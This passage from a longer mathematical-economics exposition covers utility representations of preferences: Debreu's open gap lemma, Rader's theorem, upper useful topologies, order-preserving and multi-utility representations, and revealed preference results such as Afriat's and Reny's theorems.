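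Suppose Z is divided into a non-empty lower part A and a non-empty upper part B. If A has no greatest member or B has no least member, the midpoints ensure that the least upper bound α of f on A equals the greatest lower bound β of f on B, so there is no gap between the values of f on the two parts.

Suppose instead that α < β, and let 0 < ε < β − α. Some initial part of the list contains a member of A with a number within ε of α and a member of B with a number within ε of β. Let a be the greatest member of A in that part and b the least member of B. Since A has no greatest member or B has no least, some member of Z lies strictly between a and b. The first such member on the list gets the midpoint of f(a) and f(b). This midpoint differs from (α + β)/2 by less than ε/2, so it lies strictly between α and β. But the new member belongs to A or B, so its number cannot lie there.

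For each s in S, let g(s) be the least upper bound of f(z) over all z in Z with z ≤ s. Then g agrees with f on Z. It is strictly increasing because Z contains both ends of every jump and has members between any other two members of S.

Finally, suppose g(S) has a gap. The gap divides Z into A, whose members have numbers below the gap, and B, whose members have numbers above it. The bounds α and β are different, so A has a greatest member a and B has a least member b. The formula for g assigns f(a) to any member of S between a and b, so g(S) has no values strictly between f(a) and f(b). These two numbers are therefore the ends of the gap, and both belong to g(S), so the gap is open.

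When S consists of [0, 1) and [2, 3], A contains the members of Z below 1 and has no greatest member, so the gap disappears. If 1 also belongs to S, then 1 and 2 form a jump and both belong to Z, and an open gap remains between their values.

The lemma implies that on any topological space, a continuous preference has a continuous utility function if it has any utility function. *Existence of an order-preserving function on normally preordered spaces* derives Eilenberg's and Debreu's theorems from a more general result. That result also covers the real numbers ranked by size when every set is open, a space that is neither connected nor second countable.

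*Continuous Representations of Preferences by Means of Two Continuous Functions* proves Debreu's theorem without the gap lemma by adding up countably many continuous functions with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. None of these functions falls as options improve, and whenever x ≻ y, at least one is higher at x than at y. Each term rises continuously, and so does the total, whereas each term in the weighted sum over options jumps from 0 to its full weight. Herden and Mehta (1996), in *Open gaps, metrization and utility*, show that the gap lemma and Debreu's theorem each imply the other.

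### From Wold to Debreu's correction

Economists long assumed that a utility function could represent any consumer's preferences. Uyanik and Khan's *The Continuity Postulate in Economic Theory* (2021) traces how this changed. In 1943–44, Herman Wold gave conditions under which a continuous utility function represents preferences over bundles of finitely many goods. Kenneth Arrow and Frank Hahn later wrote that Wold seemed to be the first to see the need for such conditions, although Eilenberg's theorem was already in print.

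The mathematician Paul Halmos prompted Debreu to turn to Eilenberg's work. Debreu's 1954 paper moved the problem from bundles of goods to general topological spaces. Uyanik and Khan consider allowing ties in Eilenberg's theorem a straightforward step, and they see the second theorem and the approach through gaps as Debreu's main contributions.

But the 1954 proof contained an error. According to Ouwehand, Debreu pointed it out himself in 1964, a year after Rader's paper appeared, and corrected it by proving the gap lemma, which took four pages. Jean-Yves Jaffray published another proof in 1975, and *Debreu's Gap Theorem* (Beardon, 1992) gave one more. *Debreu's open gap lemma for semiorders* (Estevan, 2020) extends the lemma to semiorders, which describe people who notice a difference only when it exceeds a threshold.

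### Is continuity a claim about people?

Economists disagree about whether continuity says anything about how people choose. Part of the difficulty is that the word has several meanings. Uyanik and Khan distinguish continuity on the whole space from weaker kinds that consider only mixtures of two options, which lie on a straight line between them. They illustrate the difference with a function that Angelo Genocchi and Giuseppe Peano published in 1884:

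f(a, b) = 2ab²/(a² + b⁴), with f(0, 0) = 0.

The function f is continuous along every straight line. But it equals 1 at every point (t², t) with t ≠ 0, and these points come arbitrarily close to (0, 0), where f is 0. The preference that ranks points of the plane by f is therefore continuous along every line but not even upper semicontinuous on the plane. Uyanik and Khan prove that this cannot happen with a quasi-concave function if the domain is convex and either open or bounded by finitely many flat faces. A function is quasi-concave if, for every r, the points where its value is at least r form a convex set.

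In 1988, Peter Wakker wrote that topological assumptions such as continuity, by themselves, merely make the mathematics run smoothly. He said they "have no empirical implications and cannot be verified or falsified by observations" (quoted in Khan and Uyanık). But he added that continuity can have empirical meaning when combined with other conditions, and he was troubled that this meaning is usually unclear.

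David Schmeidler gave an example of such a combination in 1971. He agreed that topological conditions, unlike conditions on the ranking itself, have no intuitive meaning in the behavioural sciences. But he proved that on a connected space, a transitive and continuous relation with at least one strict preference must be complete. For relations that may be incomplete, continuity here means that, for every option x, the sets of options strictly better than x and strictly worse than x are open, and the sets of options at least as good as x and at most as good as x are closed.

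The proof uses connectedness twice. Suppose x ≻ y. The set of options worse than x or better than y is open. By transitivity, it is also the set of options at most as good as x or at least as good as y, so it is closed too. In a connected space, a non-empty set that is both open and closed is the whole space. So every option is worse than x or better than y.

Suppose two options v and w are not comparable. If v is worse than x, applying the same argument to x ≻ v shows that w is worse than x or better than v. Since w is not comparable to v, it must be worse than x. The options better than both v and w therefore form a non-empty open set. An option at least as good as both cannot tie with either, since v and w would then be comparable. So the same set contains every option at least as good as both, which makes it closed. It must then be the whole space, which would make v better than itself.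 If v is not worse than x, it is better than y, and the same argument works with the order reversed.

Khan and Uyanık take results of this kind as evidence against treating continuity as innocuous. They are right when continuity is combined with transitivity. Anyone who assumes that a person's preference over perfectly divisible goods is continuous and transitive has also assumed that the person can compare every pair of bundles, unless the person has no strict preferences. This is consistent with Wakker's point that finitely many choices cannot refute continuity on its own.

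Upper semicontinuity does not have this consequence. Suppose again that the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and that 1 is better than everything else but the person cannot compare the other options with one another. The relation is transitive, its worse sets are open, and the space is connected, but the relation is incomplete. Schmeidler's theorem does not apply because the better set of 0 is {1}, which is not open.

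## Other topologies and incomplete preferences

Rader's theorem assumes that the space of options has a countable base and that the ranking is complete. In a metric space, no condition weaker than separability is enough, but the result also holds in some non-metric spaces without a countable base. If the ranking is incomplete, several definitions of upper semicontinuity are no longer equivalent, and only some of them still guarantee that there is an upper semicontinuous function that respects the ranking.

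### Useful and upper useful topologies

A topology is useful if every continuous preference relation on it has a continuous utility function. It is upper useful, or completely useful, if every upper semicontinuous preference relation on it has an upper semicontinuous utility function. In these terms, Rader's theorem is that every second countable topology is upper useful. Every upper useful topology is also useful, because any continuous preference relation that has a utility function also has a continuous one.

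According to Bosi and Franzoi, Gianni Bosi and Gerhard Herden proved in 2002 that a metrizable topology, meaning one that comes from a distance, is upper useful exactly when it is separable. Rader's theorem shows that separability is sufficient, since a separable metrizable space has a countable base.

The other direction has a short proof. Suppose a space with a distance is not separable. Then for some ε > 0 it contains uncountably many points at least ε apart. (Otherwise, for each n, a largest possible collection of points at least 1/n apart would be countable, and the union of these collections would be a countable dense set.) Match one of these points with each countable ordinal, and draw an open ball of radius ε/3 around each matched point, so that the balls do not overlap. Rank the options in the balls by their ordinals, with later ones better, and put everything outside the balls at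 the top. Every worse set is a union of balls, so the preference is upper semicontinuous. But it contains a copy of the countable ordinals, so it has no utility function.

Requiring full continuity does not help. Bosi and Sbaiz cite a 1995 theorem by Estévez and Hervés that a metrizable topology is useful exactly when it has a countable base. The three properties are therefore equivalent for metrizable spaces.

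A useful topology that does not come from a distance may not be upper useful. Bosi and Sbaiz give the example of the space of functions that assign each real number a value from 0 to 1, where functions converge if their values converge at each real number. This space is connected and separable, so it is useful by Debreu's extension of Eilenberg's theorem. To see that it is not upper useful, choose a different real number r(α) for each countable ordinal α. Rank each function f by the first α with f(r(α)) > 0, with later ordinals better, and put functions with no such α at the top. If f is first positive at r(α), the functions worse than f are those that are positive at r(β) for some β < α. They form an open set, because a positive value stays positive under small changes. This ranking also contains a copy of the countable ordinals, so no utility function represents it.

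A topology can also be upper useful without a countable base. On the real line, let the open sets be the empty set, the whole line and all rays [a, ∞) and (a, ∞). If a preference is upper semicontinuous and x ≻ y, then W(x) is a ray that contains y but not x, so x < y. Hence a smaller number is always at least as good as a larger one. Whenever x ≻ y, any rational q between them satisfies x ≽ q ≽ y, so the rationals satisfy Debreu's condition and a utility function exists. Every base must include each ray [a, ∞), because no smaller open set contains a, so no base is countable.

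### Which topologies are upper useful

Bosi and Sbaiz characterise upper useful topologies through nested families of open sets. The worse sets of an upper semicontinuous preference form such a family. Conversely, every nested family of open sets defines an upper semicontinuous preference, in which x ≽ y if every set in the family that contains x also contains y. The worse set W(x) is then the union of the sets in the family that do not contain x.

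They call a topology strongly separable if every nested family of open sets meets two requirements, which amount to the following:

- There is a countable set Y of options such that, whenever the family contains three sets O′ ⊂ O″ ⊂ O, all different, some option in Y lies in O but not in O′.
- At most countably many sets in the family are isolated, meaning strictly larger than the union of all smaller ones and strictly smaller than the intersection of all larger ones.

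A topology is upper useful exactly when it is strongly separable. To show that strong separability is enough, we apply it to the worse sets W(x) of an upper semicontinuous preference, which gives a countable set Y of options. If x ≻ z ≻ y, then Y contains some d in W(x) but not in W(y), so x ≻ d ≽ y. If x ≻ y and nothing lies between them, W(x) is isolated, so there are only countably many such jumps, up to ties. Adding to Y one option for each jump gives a countable set that satisfies Debreu's condition.

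Bosi and Sbaiz also introduce super-short topologies. One nested family is richer than another if every set in the poorer family is a union or an intersection of sets in the richer one, but not the other way round. A topology is super-short if no uncountably long sequence of nested families keeps getting richer. They prove that being super-short is also equivalent to upper usefulness.

Their theorem also lists a simpler condition, that every nested family of open sets generates a second countable topology. This condition is sufficient for a topology to be upper useful but, contrary to the theorem, not necessary. The topology of rays is upper useful, but its open sets form a nested family and it has no countable base, so it fails the condition.

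A simpler condition is necessary for a topology to be upper useful. Every subset must be separable, and every collection of open sets that covers a subset must include countably many that cover it. Bosi, Daris and Sbaiz (2024), in *New characterizations of completely useful topologies in mathematical utility theory*, show that this condition is not sufficient. They describe two kinds of counterexample, one based on a lexicographic ranking like the tenant's and the other on an Aronszajn chain, and prove that the condition is sufficient when both kinds are ruled out.

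If there are no Souslin chains, the requirement about isolated sets always guarantees upper usefulness on its own. Bosi and Sbaiz report that the converse also holds. The usual axioms of set theory therefore do not settle whether this requirement alone is enough. Such questions do not arise for bundles of finitely many goods, which form a separable space with a distance.

### A Hilbert space with too many subspaces

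De Pascale and Pegon work in the non-separable Hilbert space of real-valued functions on the real line whose squared values have a finite sum. For each real number t, let Vₜ be the subspace of functions that are zero at every point from t onward, and let Wₜ be the subspace of functions that are zero at every point after t. These subspaces are nested, since Vₜ is strictly contained in Wₜ, and Wₛ is contained in Vₜ whenever s < t.

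No utility function can represent the ranking of these functions by how early they become permanently zero, because it would need a separate interval of numbers for every t. But De Pascale and Pegon want a set of observed choices that no utility function fits. This is a stronger result because choices usually don't determine a whole ranking, so they may be compatible with several rankings, some of which have utility functions.

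An observation consists of a chosen option x and a list of prices p, one for each real number. Prices can be negative, and an option's cost is the sum of its values, each multiplied by its price. A utility function fits the observation if every option that costs less than x has lower utility than x. The data contain every pair (x, p) for which some subspace in the family contains x and every option in that subspace costs zero at prices p.

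These data contain no cycles. If y is strictly cheaper than x at such prices, y lies outside the free subspace containing x. Any free subspace observed with y is therefore strictly larger, so a sequence of such steps cannot return to x.

Suppose a utility function u fits the data. Let vₜ be a function in Vₜ that is positive at t − 1, t − 1/2, t − 1/3 and so on, with values that shrink fast enough for their squares to have a finite sum. Any option y outside Vₜ is non-zero at some s ≥ t. Set the price at s to −y(s) and all other prices to zero. Everything in Vₜ then costs 0, while y costs −y(s)² < 0, so u(y) < u(vₜ). In particular, u(eₜ) < u(vₜ), where eₜ is the function that equals 1 at t and 0 elsewhere.

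Similarly, everything outside Wₛ is worse than eₛ. If s < t, then vₜ lies outside Wₛ, so u(vₜ) < u(eₛ). The intervals from u(eₜ) to u(vₜ) therefore do not overlap, and there is one for every real t, so u cannot exist. By contrast, De Pascale and Pegon prove that in a separable Banach space, every data set without such cycles has a utility function that fits it.

### Why one function cannot show unranked pairs

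Suppose someone compares job offers (a, b) by pay a and free time b, and considers one offer at least as good as another only if it has at least as much of both. This ranking is transitive but incomplete, since it leaves (5, 1) and (2, 6) unranked.

No utility function can represent an incomplete preference, because a utility function ranks every pair. We also can't represent unranked pairs by giving both offers the same number. The offer (5, 1) is unranked against both (2, 6) and (1, 5), so all three would need the same number, even though (2, 6) is better than (1, 5).

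One response is to require less of the utility function. A function u is order-preserving, or a Richter–Peleg utility, if u(x) ≥ u(y) whenever x ≽ y, and u(x) > u(y) whenever x ≻ y. For the job offers, a + b and 2a + b are both order-preserving, but they rank (5, 1) and (2, 6) differently, since a + b gives them 6 and 8 while 2a + b gives them 11 and 10. Gorno and Monteiro (2026), in *Existence of Richter-Peleg Representation for General Preferences*, trace the approach to papers by Robert Aumann from 1962 and 1964, which gave sufficient conditions for such a function to exist when the options are lotteries. Marcel Richter in 1966 and Bezalel Peleg in 1970 added conditions for other settings.

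An option that maximises an order-preserving function is undominated, meaning that no available option is better, but maximising the function may miss other undominated options. *Representing preorders with injective monotones* (Hack, Braun and Gottwald, 2021) illustrates this with a ranking of probability distributions by uncertainty. One distribution is at least as uncertain as another if, for every k, its k largest probabilities add up to no more than the other's k largest. The distributions (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) are unranked, because the first has the higher largest probability but the second has the higher total for its two largest. Shannon entropy is order-preserving for this ranking, and is about 0.950 for the first distribution and 0.943 for the second. In a choice between these two, maximising entropy would therefore never select the second, although it is undominated.

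Gorno and Monteiro prove that if a transitive ranking has an order-preserving function, then for each set of options it has one whose maximisers are exactly the undominated options in that set. For the offers (5, 1) and (2, 6), 5a + 3b is such a function, since it gives both offers a value of 28. Different sets may require different functions.

### Multi-utility representations

Another response is to use a multi-utility representation, which is a family of functions such that x ≽ y exactly when u(x) ≥ u(y) for every u in the family. The functions a and b represent the job offers this way. The family preserves the distinction between unranked pairs and ties that a single function loses, because all its functions give tied options equal values, while at least two order an unranked pair oppositely. Neither a nor b is order-preserving by itself, since a, for example, gives (1, 2) and (1, 1)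 the same value. But the functions a + b/n and b + a/n, for all positive whole numbers n, also form a multi-utility representation, and each of them is order-preserving.

Every transitive ranking in which each option is at least as good as itself has a multi-utility representation. As Hack and colleagues explain, we can build one by taking, for each option z, the function that equals 1 at options at least as good as z and 0 elsewhere. If x ≽ y, transitivity ensures that none of these functions is higher at y than at x. If x ≽ y fails, the function for z = y is 1 at y and 0 at x.

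This construction works even for the tenant's lexicographic ranking, which has no utility function, so we learn little from the existence of a multi-utility representation. The number of functions it needs matters more. If countably many are enough, we can rescale them to take values between 0 and 1 and add them with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. When x ≻ y, no function is lower at x than at y and at least one is higher, so the sum is order-preserving. For a complete ranking like the tenant's, an order-preserving function would be a utility function. Since the tenant's ranking has none, it needs uncountably many functions.

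### When an order-preserving function exists

Gorno and Monteiro characterise the relations that have an order-preserving function, without assuming completeness, transitivity or a topology. One requirement is strong acyclicity, which rules out cycles of weak preferences that include a strict one. If the set of options is countable, strong acyclicity is enough.

Strong acyclicity excludes some plausible preferences. Suppose a person is indifferent between quantities that differ by at most 1 and prefers the larger of any two that differ by more. The person is then indifferent between 0 and 0.6, and between 0.6 and 1.2, but prefers 1.2 to 0. An order-preserving function would have to give all three the same value and also give 1.2 a higher value than 0, so none exists. If we instead describe the close pairs as unranked, u(t) = t is order-preserving. Whether an order-preserving function exists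 can therefore depend on whether we record "no noticeable difference" as indifference or as a missing comparison.

For uncountable sets, preferences must also satisfy a generalisation of Debreu's condition. Debreu uses countably many options to separate the others. Gorno and Monteiro instead use countably many non-overlapping sets, none of which contains a strictly ranked pair. Whenever x ≻ y, one of these sets must come between x and y. For the job offers, we can use the sets of offers with a + b = q, for each rational q. If x ≻ y, their totals differ, so the line segment between them contains an offer with a rational total. That offer is no better than x and no worse than y.

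The relation's transitive closure, which adds every comparison that follows by transitivity, must embed in a ranking that has such a countable collection of sets, but the relation itself need not have one. Gorno and Monteiro show that this allowance is necessary by giving an example of an incomplete ranking that has an order-preserving function but no such collection. For complete and transitive rankings, their theorem reduces to Debreu's.

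Gorno and Monteiro apply the theorem to a problem in welfare economics. Suppose we want to evaluate infinite sequences of well-being, one number per generation, so that raising one generation's well-being without lowering any other's is an improvement, and swapping two generations makes no difference. Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra proved in 2003 that no real-valued function can do this. Gorno and Monteiro show that Basu and Mitra's result is exactly the statement that the incomplete ranking defined by these two principles fails the separation requirement.

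### Versions of upper semicontinuity

None of these results guarantees that the order-preserving function is upper semicontinuous. That requires a condition on the topology, and whether the preferences are complete matters again. Bosi and Franzoi distinguish four conditions. In the table, a set is decreasing if it contains every option that is no better than one of its members.

| Condition | Requirement |
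|---|---|
| Upper semicontinuous | For every x, the options worse than x form an open set |
| Upper semiclosed | For every x, the options at least as good as x form a closed set |
| Strongly upper semicontinuous | Every x has an open decreasing set that contains all worse options but not x, and better options have strictly larger sets |
| Weakly upper semicontinuous | Whenever x ≻ y, some open decreasing set contains y but not x |

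For complete rankings, all four conditions in the table are equivalent. For incomplete ones, each of the first two implies strong upper semicontinuity, which implies weak upper semicontinuity. Neither of the first two implies the other. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the only strict preference is for 1 over 0. At most two options are at least as good as any given one, so the ranking is upper semiclosed, but the set of options worse than 1, W(1) = {0}, is not open. Now suppose instead that every number above 0.5 is better than every number below 0.5, and all other pairs are unranked. The worse sets are [0, 0.5) and the empty set, which are both open, but the set of options at least as good as 0 consists of 0 and everything above 0.5, which is not closed.

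Weak upper semicontinuity is not enough to extend Rader's theorem, but Bosi and Franzoi's claim to this effect, which they derive from a 2005 paper by Bosi and Herden, is too broad. They consider a space where any two points have non-overlapping open sets around them and every weakly upper semicontinuous ranking without ties has an upper semicontinuous order-preserving function. They conclude that every subset of such a space must be open, at least after we remove one point. The rational numbers are a counterexample. There are only countably many pairs x ≻ y, and each has an open decreasing set that contains y but not x. For each pair, take the function that equals 0 on this set and 1 elsewhere, and add these functions up with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The sum is order-preserving and upper semicontinuous. On the real line, however, weak upper semicontinuity does not guarantee such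 a function, as the next example shows.

### The generalised theorem and a counterexample

Bosi and Franzoi's generalised Rader theorem states that every strongly upper semicontinuous ranking on a second countable space, complete or not, has an upper semicontinuous order-preserving function. Their proof uses the base sum, which may not be upper semicontinuous even when the ranking is complete. Other proofs establish the theorem for complete rankings, but it fails for some incomplete rankings on the real line.

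There are as many uncountable closed sets of real numbers as there are real numbers. Each such set C, other than the whole line, contains as many points as the line does, and so does its complement. By the axiom of choice, we can go through these sets in a transfinite sequence and pick for each C a point a in C and a point b outside it, without using any point twice. We rank each b above its own a and leave all other pairs unranked. At most two options are at least as good as any given one, so the ranking is upper semiclosed and therefore strongly upper semicontinuous.

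Suppose u is an upper semicontinuous order-preserving function for this ranking. For every rational q, the options with utility at least q form a closed set. If this set were uncountable but not the whole line, it would be one of the sets C. Its point a would then have utility at least q and its point b would have utility below q, which is impossible because b is better than a.

So for every rational q, the set is either countable or the whole line. The sets cannot all be countable, because together they cover the line. Let m be the least upper bound of the values of q for which the set is the whole line. Then every option has utility at least m, and only countably many have utility above m. But every b has higher utility than its a, so its utility is above m. There are uncountably many points b, which is a contradiction, so u does not exist.

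The ranking does have an order-preserving function, which equals 1 at every point b and 0 elsewhere. More generally, Bosi and Franzoi's base sum is order-preserving under their assumptions if tied options have the same open set. Only the claim that this sum is upper semicontinuous is false.

### What holds for incomplete rankings

Rader's theorem extends to incomplete rankings whose worse sets are open. Bosi and Sbaiz state that on any upper useful topology, every such ranking has an upper semicontinuous order-preserving function. Their proof first extends the ranking to a complete, upper semicontinuous one, but it relies only on weak upper semicontinuity, which is not enough for this step.

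A different argument uses a standard extension theorem, which gives a complete and transitive ranking ≽′ that keeps all the weak and strict preferences of ≽. This ranking may not be upper semicontinuous, but it can be used to construct one that is. Let W(z) be the set of options worse than z under ≽, and for each option y, let O(y) be the union of the sets W(z) over all z with y ≽′ z. The sets O(y) are open and nested, so they define a complete, upper semicontinuous preference in which x is at least as good as y if every O(z) that contains x also contains y.

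This preference preserves the original weak and strict rankings. Suppose x ≽ y and O(z) contains x. Then x is worse than some w with z ≽′ w, so y is also worse than w, and O(z) contains y. Now suppose x ≻ y. Then W(x) contains y, so O(x) does too. But O(x) does not contain x. If it did, x would be worse than some w with x ≽′ w, which is impossible because ≽′ keeps all strict preferences. So x is strictly better than y in the new preference. Because the topology is upper useful, the new preference has an upper semicontinuous utility function, and this function is order-preserving for the original ranking.

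If worse sets are open, every non-empty compact set also contains an undominated option, even without a countable base. Voorneveld and Weibull prove this for complete rankings, and their proof extends to incomplete ones with only one change. Among the finitely many options whose worse sets cover the compact set, we take an undominated one instead of the best.

A ranking is upper semiclosed exactly when it has a multi-utility representation by upper semicontinuous functions. If the options at least as good as z form a closed set, the function that equals 1 on this set and 0 elsewhere is upper semicontinuous, and these functions, one for each z, together represent the ranking. Conversely, given such a representation, the set of options at least as good as z is the intersection of the closed sets where u(x) ≥ u(z), one for each u in the family, so it is closed. The counterexample on the real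 line therefore has such a representation, even though it has no single upper semicontinuous order-preserving function.

Bosi and colleagues cite a theorem by Özgür Evren and Efe Ok that gives a finite representation when the space has a countable base, the ranking is upper semiclosed, and every set of mutually unranked options is finite. A buyer who can compare any two flats and any two houses, but no flat with a house, meets the last condition, since at most two options can be mutually unranked. The sum of finitely many upper semicontinuous functions is upper semicontinuous, so when all three conditions hold, the ranking also has an upper semicontinuous order-preserving function. The job offers do not meet the finiteness condition, because all offers with a + b = 1 are mutually unranked, but the two functions a and b still represent the ranking.

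## What finite choice data can show about a utility function

Order separability and continuity are conditions on infinitely many options, but an observer sees only finitely many choices. Any finite set of complete, transitive comparisons fits some utility function, even if no utility function represents the person's full ranking.

### Finitely many comparisons

Suppose an observer knows how a person ranks every pair in a finite set of options, and the answers are transitive. The observer can define a utility function on this set by giving each option a value equal to the number of options in the set that are worse than it. Giving every other option in X the value 0 extends the function to all of X. So no such finite data set can show that a person's ranking has no utility function.

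An infinite list of options would not help, because every preference relation on a countable set also has a utility function.

Finitely many comparisons cannot refute continuity either, if the options are points on a line or in space, because a continuous function can take any given values at finitely many points. Here, though, an infinite list of comparisons can. If someone with lexicographic preferences compares (1/2, 1) with (1/2, 0) and with (1/2 + 1/n, 0) for every n, the answers together rule out upper semicontinuity, but no finite number of them does.

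Finite data can reveal a cycle, as in Dean's example of a person who chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. If all three choices express strict preferences, no transitive ranking fits them. But someone indifferent among the three options could make the same choices, so the observer needs a way to distinguish strict preference from indifference. If the observer can do this but sees only some of the comparisons, the test for whether a utility function fits them is again strong acyclicity, which requires that no cycle of weak preferences contain a strict one.

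### Lexicographic choices on a grid

Suppose a person ranks pairs (x, y) of numbers from 0 to 1 lexicographically, with x first. This ranking has no utility function. An observer sees the person's choices between all pairs on a grid with steps of 1/n, where x and y take the values 0, 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. The function

uₙ(x, y) = x + y/(n + 1)

fits every choice. If two pairs have the same x, the one with the larger y gets the higher value. If their x values differ, they differ by at least 1/n, while the y terms differ by at most 1/(n + 1), which is less.

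For n = 10, the grid has 121 pairs and 7,260 comparisons, and the weight on y is 1/11. The function assigns 0.5 to (0.5, 0) and about 0.491 to (0.4, 1), so it ranks them as the person does. For n = 1000, there are about 502 billion comparisons, and the weight is 1/1001.

The function x + wy fits the choices for every weight w strictly between 0 and 1/n. A fine enough grid can therefore rule out any particular positive weight, but no grid rules out all of them. For example, someone who maximises x + y/1001 makes the same choices as the lexicographic person on every grid with n up to 1000.

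As the grid gets finer, the weight on y goes to zero and uₙ converges to the function x. This limit gives (0.5, 0) and (0.5, 1) the same value, although the person prefers the second and every uₙ ranks it higher. The learner therefore fits every finite sample but converges to the wrong ranking. Rescaling to (n + 1)x + y fits the same choices and keeps the weight on y at 1, but the values then grow without limit wherever x is positive. No sequence of fitted functions can converge to a utility function for this person, because no utility function represents these preferences.

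Every uₙ ranks pairs with the same x correctly. The function u₁₀₀₀ makes mistakes only when the x values differ by less than 1/1001 and the pair with the smaller x has a large enough advantage in y. If the pairs are random points in the square, this happens in about one comparison in 3,000. For any two pairs, uₙ ranks them correctly once n is large enough, but pairs with closer x values need a larger n. A fitted utility function can therefore predict almost all of a person's choices even if no utility function represents that person's preferences.

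### Afriat's theorem for purchases

A purchase at known prices gives more information than a single comparison, because the shopper has passed over every other affordable bundle. In 1967 the economist Sydney Afriat showed when a finite set of purchases fits a utility function. A function fits if no affordable bundle has higher utility than the chosen one and every cheaper bundle has lower utility. Without the second requirement, a constant function would fit any purchases. Dean derives that requirement from local non-satiation, the assumption that there is always a better bundle close to any bundle. If a cheaper bundle were as good as the chosen one, some bundle near it would be better than the chosen one and still affordable.

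A purchase reveals a preference for the chosen bundle over any that cost the same or less at the time, and a strict preference over any that cost less. The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out cycles of revealed preferences that include a strict one. By Afriat's theorem, a finite set of purchases at positive prices fits a utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP, and the function can then be chosen to be continuous, concave and strictly increasing in every good.

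Suppose rice costs 2 euros a kilo and milk 1 euro a litre, and a shopper buys 5 kilos and 10 litres for 20 euros. The next week both prices are 1 euro, and the shopper buys 6 kilos and 6 litres for 12 euros. The second bundle would have cost 18 euros in the first week, so the first purchase reveals a strict preference for the first bundle. The first bundle would have cost 15 euros in the second week, more than the shopper spent, so the second purchase doesn't reveal a preference for the second bundle over the first, and the data satisfy GARP.

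To construct a utility function, Afriat assigns each purchase i a utility uᵢ and a positive number λᵢ, which acts as the value of an extra euro. Writing xᵢ for the bundle and pᵢ for the prices, these numbers must satisfy

uᵢ ≤ uⱼ + λⱼ pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ)

for all purchases i and j, where pⱼ·(xᵢ − xⱼ) is the extra cost of bundle i over bundle j at the prices of purchase j. In the example, u₁ = 3, u₂ = 1 and λ₁ = λ₂ = 1 work. For a kilos of rice and b litres of milk, they give the utility function

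u(a, b) = the smaller of 2a + b − 17 and a + b − 11.

The first expression is 3 plus the bundle's cost in euros at the first week's prices, minus 20. The second is 1 plus its cost at the second week's prices, minus 12. The first week's purchase gets utility 3, and the second week's gets 1. Anything affordable in the first week gets at most 3, and anything affordable in the second gets at most 1.

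Suppose instead that in the second week rice costs 1 euro and milk 2 euros, and the shopper buys 2 kilos and 12 litres for 26 euros. This bundle would have cost only 16 euros in the first week, and the first bundle would have cost 25 euros in the second. Each choice reveals a strict preference for the bundle bought over the other bundle, so no utility function fits both choices.

Dean points out that if finite purchase data fit any locally non-satiated utility function, they also fit one that is continuous, concave and strictly monotonic. Such data therefore cannot test for these three properties once non-satiation is assumed.

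### Infinitely many purchases

*A Characterization of Rationalizable Consumer Behavior* (Reny, 2014) extends Afriat's theorem to infinite data sets. Any set of purchases, with nonnegative quantities and with nonnegative prices that are not all zero, fits a utility function exactly when it satisfies GARP. The function can be quasi-concave and strictly increasing, meaning that more of every good gives higher utility. Since a violation of GARP is a finite cycle, if a demand function is inconsistent with utility maximisation, some finite set of its choices is enough to prove it.

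For finite data, Reny defines the utility of a bundle x using chains of purchases. The first purchase in a chain must have cost at least as much as x would have cost at the same prices. Each further purchase must have cost at least as much as the one before it in the chain would have cost at the further purchase's prices. Each comparison gives a cost difference that is zero or negative, and the utility of x is the lowest total over all chains. (If x would have cost more than the chosen bundle at every purchase's prices, its utility comes from a fixed increasing function with values between 0 and 1.) In the first example above, the first bundle gets 0 and the second gets −2, because the second would have cost 2 euros less than the first in the first week. In the example that violates GARP, every trip round the cycle adds −4 and −1, so the totals have no lower bound.

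A limit of functions that fit larger and larger parts of the data could lose strict preferences, as happened on the grid. Reny prevents this by fixing a list of bundles y₁, y₂, … that is dense among bundles with positive quantities of every good. If a bundle has less of every good than yₖ, its utility must be lower than that of yₖ by at least 2⁻ᵏ times its smallest proportional shortfall in any good. This minimum gap does not shrink as more data are added. Whenever one bundle has more of every good than another, some yₖ lies between them, so the limit still ranks them strictly.

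This doesn't preserve every preference that Afriat's construction preserves. Consider a shopper who wants as much rice as possible and uses milk only to break ties. At positive prices, this shopper spends everything on rice. If a is the amount of rice and b the amount of milk, the utility function a + εb fits any finite set of such purchases when ε is positive and small enough. The function a fits all possible purchases at positive prices, but no utility function u that is strictly increasing in milk does. If a′ > a, rice costs 1 euro and milk costs a′ − a euros, a shopper with a′ euros buys (a′, 0) even though (a, 1) costs the same, so u(a, 1) ≤ u(a′, 0). If u were also strictly increasing in milk, the intervals between u(a, 0) and u(a, 1) for different values of a would be uncountably many and non-overlapping, which is impossible.

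GARP does not guarantee a continuous or concave utility function for infinite data sets either. Reny gives examples that satisfy GARP but where every utility function that fits the data fails to be upper semicontinuous, lower semicontinuous or concave.

Gonczarowski, Kominers and Shorrer (2025), in *To infinity and beyond*, use logic to extend results from finite to infinite data. They assign a true-or-false variable to each claim "a is better than b", and write the choices and the requirements of a strict ranking as statements about these variables. There may be infinitely many statements, but each involves only a few variables. By the compactness theorem of propositional logic, all the statements can hold together if every finite collection of them can. So if every finite part of the data fits a strict ranking, a single strict ranking fits all the data.

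A ranking obtained this way may have no utility function, as the lexicographic example shows. For purchase data, however, Gonczarowski and colleagues also use the method to give another proof of Reny's theorem, which gives a real-valued utility.

### Where Rader's theorem enters

De Pascale and Pegon also extend Afriat's theorem to infinite data in separable Banach spaces. Their theorem requires only that strictly cheaper bundles have lower utility. It replaces GARP with a weaker axiom, which forbids only cycles in which every revealed preference is strict. The fitted function can be upper semicontinuous and quasi-concave.

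The proof first constructs a ranking from the data.

1. Add observations until no more can be added without creating a cycle of strict revealed preferences.
2. Rank x at least as high as y if every option that these data reveal as better than x, directly or through a chain, is also revealed as better than y. For every y, the options at least as good as y then form a closed, convex set, but the ranking may be incomplete.
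3. Extend the ranking to a complete one that keeps its strict preferences. This step uses the axiom of choice.
4. Replace the sets of options at least as good as a given one by their closures, and let these closed sets define the final ranking.

The final ranking is complete, transitive and upper semicontinuous. Since a separable Banach space has a countable base, Rader's theorem implies that the ranking has an upper semicontinuous utility function. The earlier steps also work in some non-separable spaces, including all non-separable Hilbert spaces, but applying Rader's theorem can fail there.

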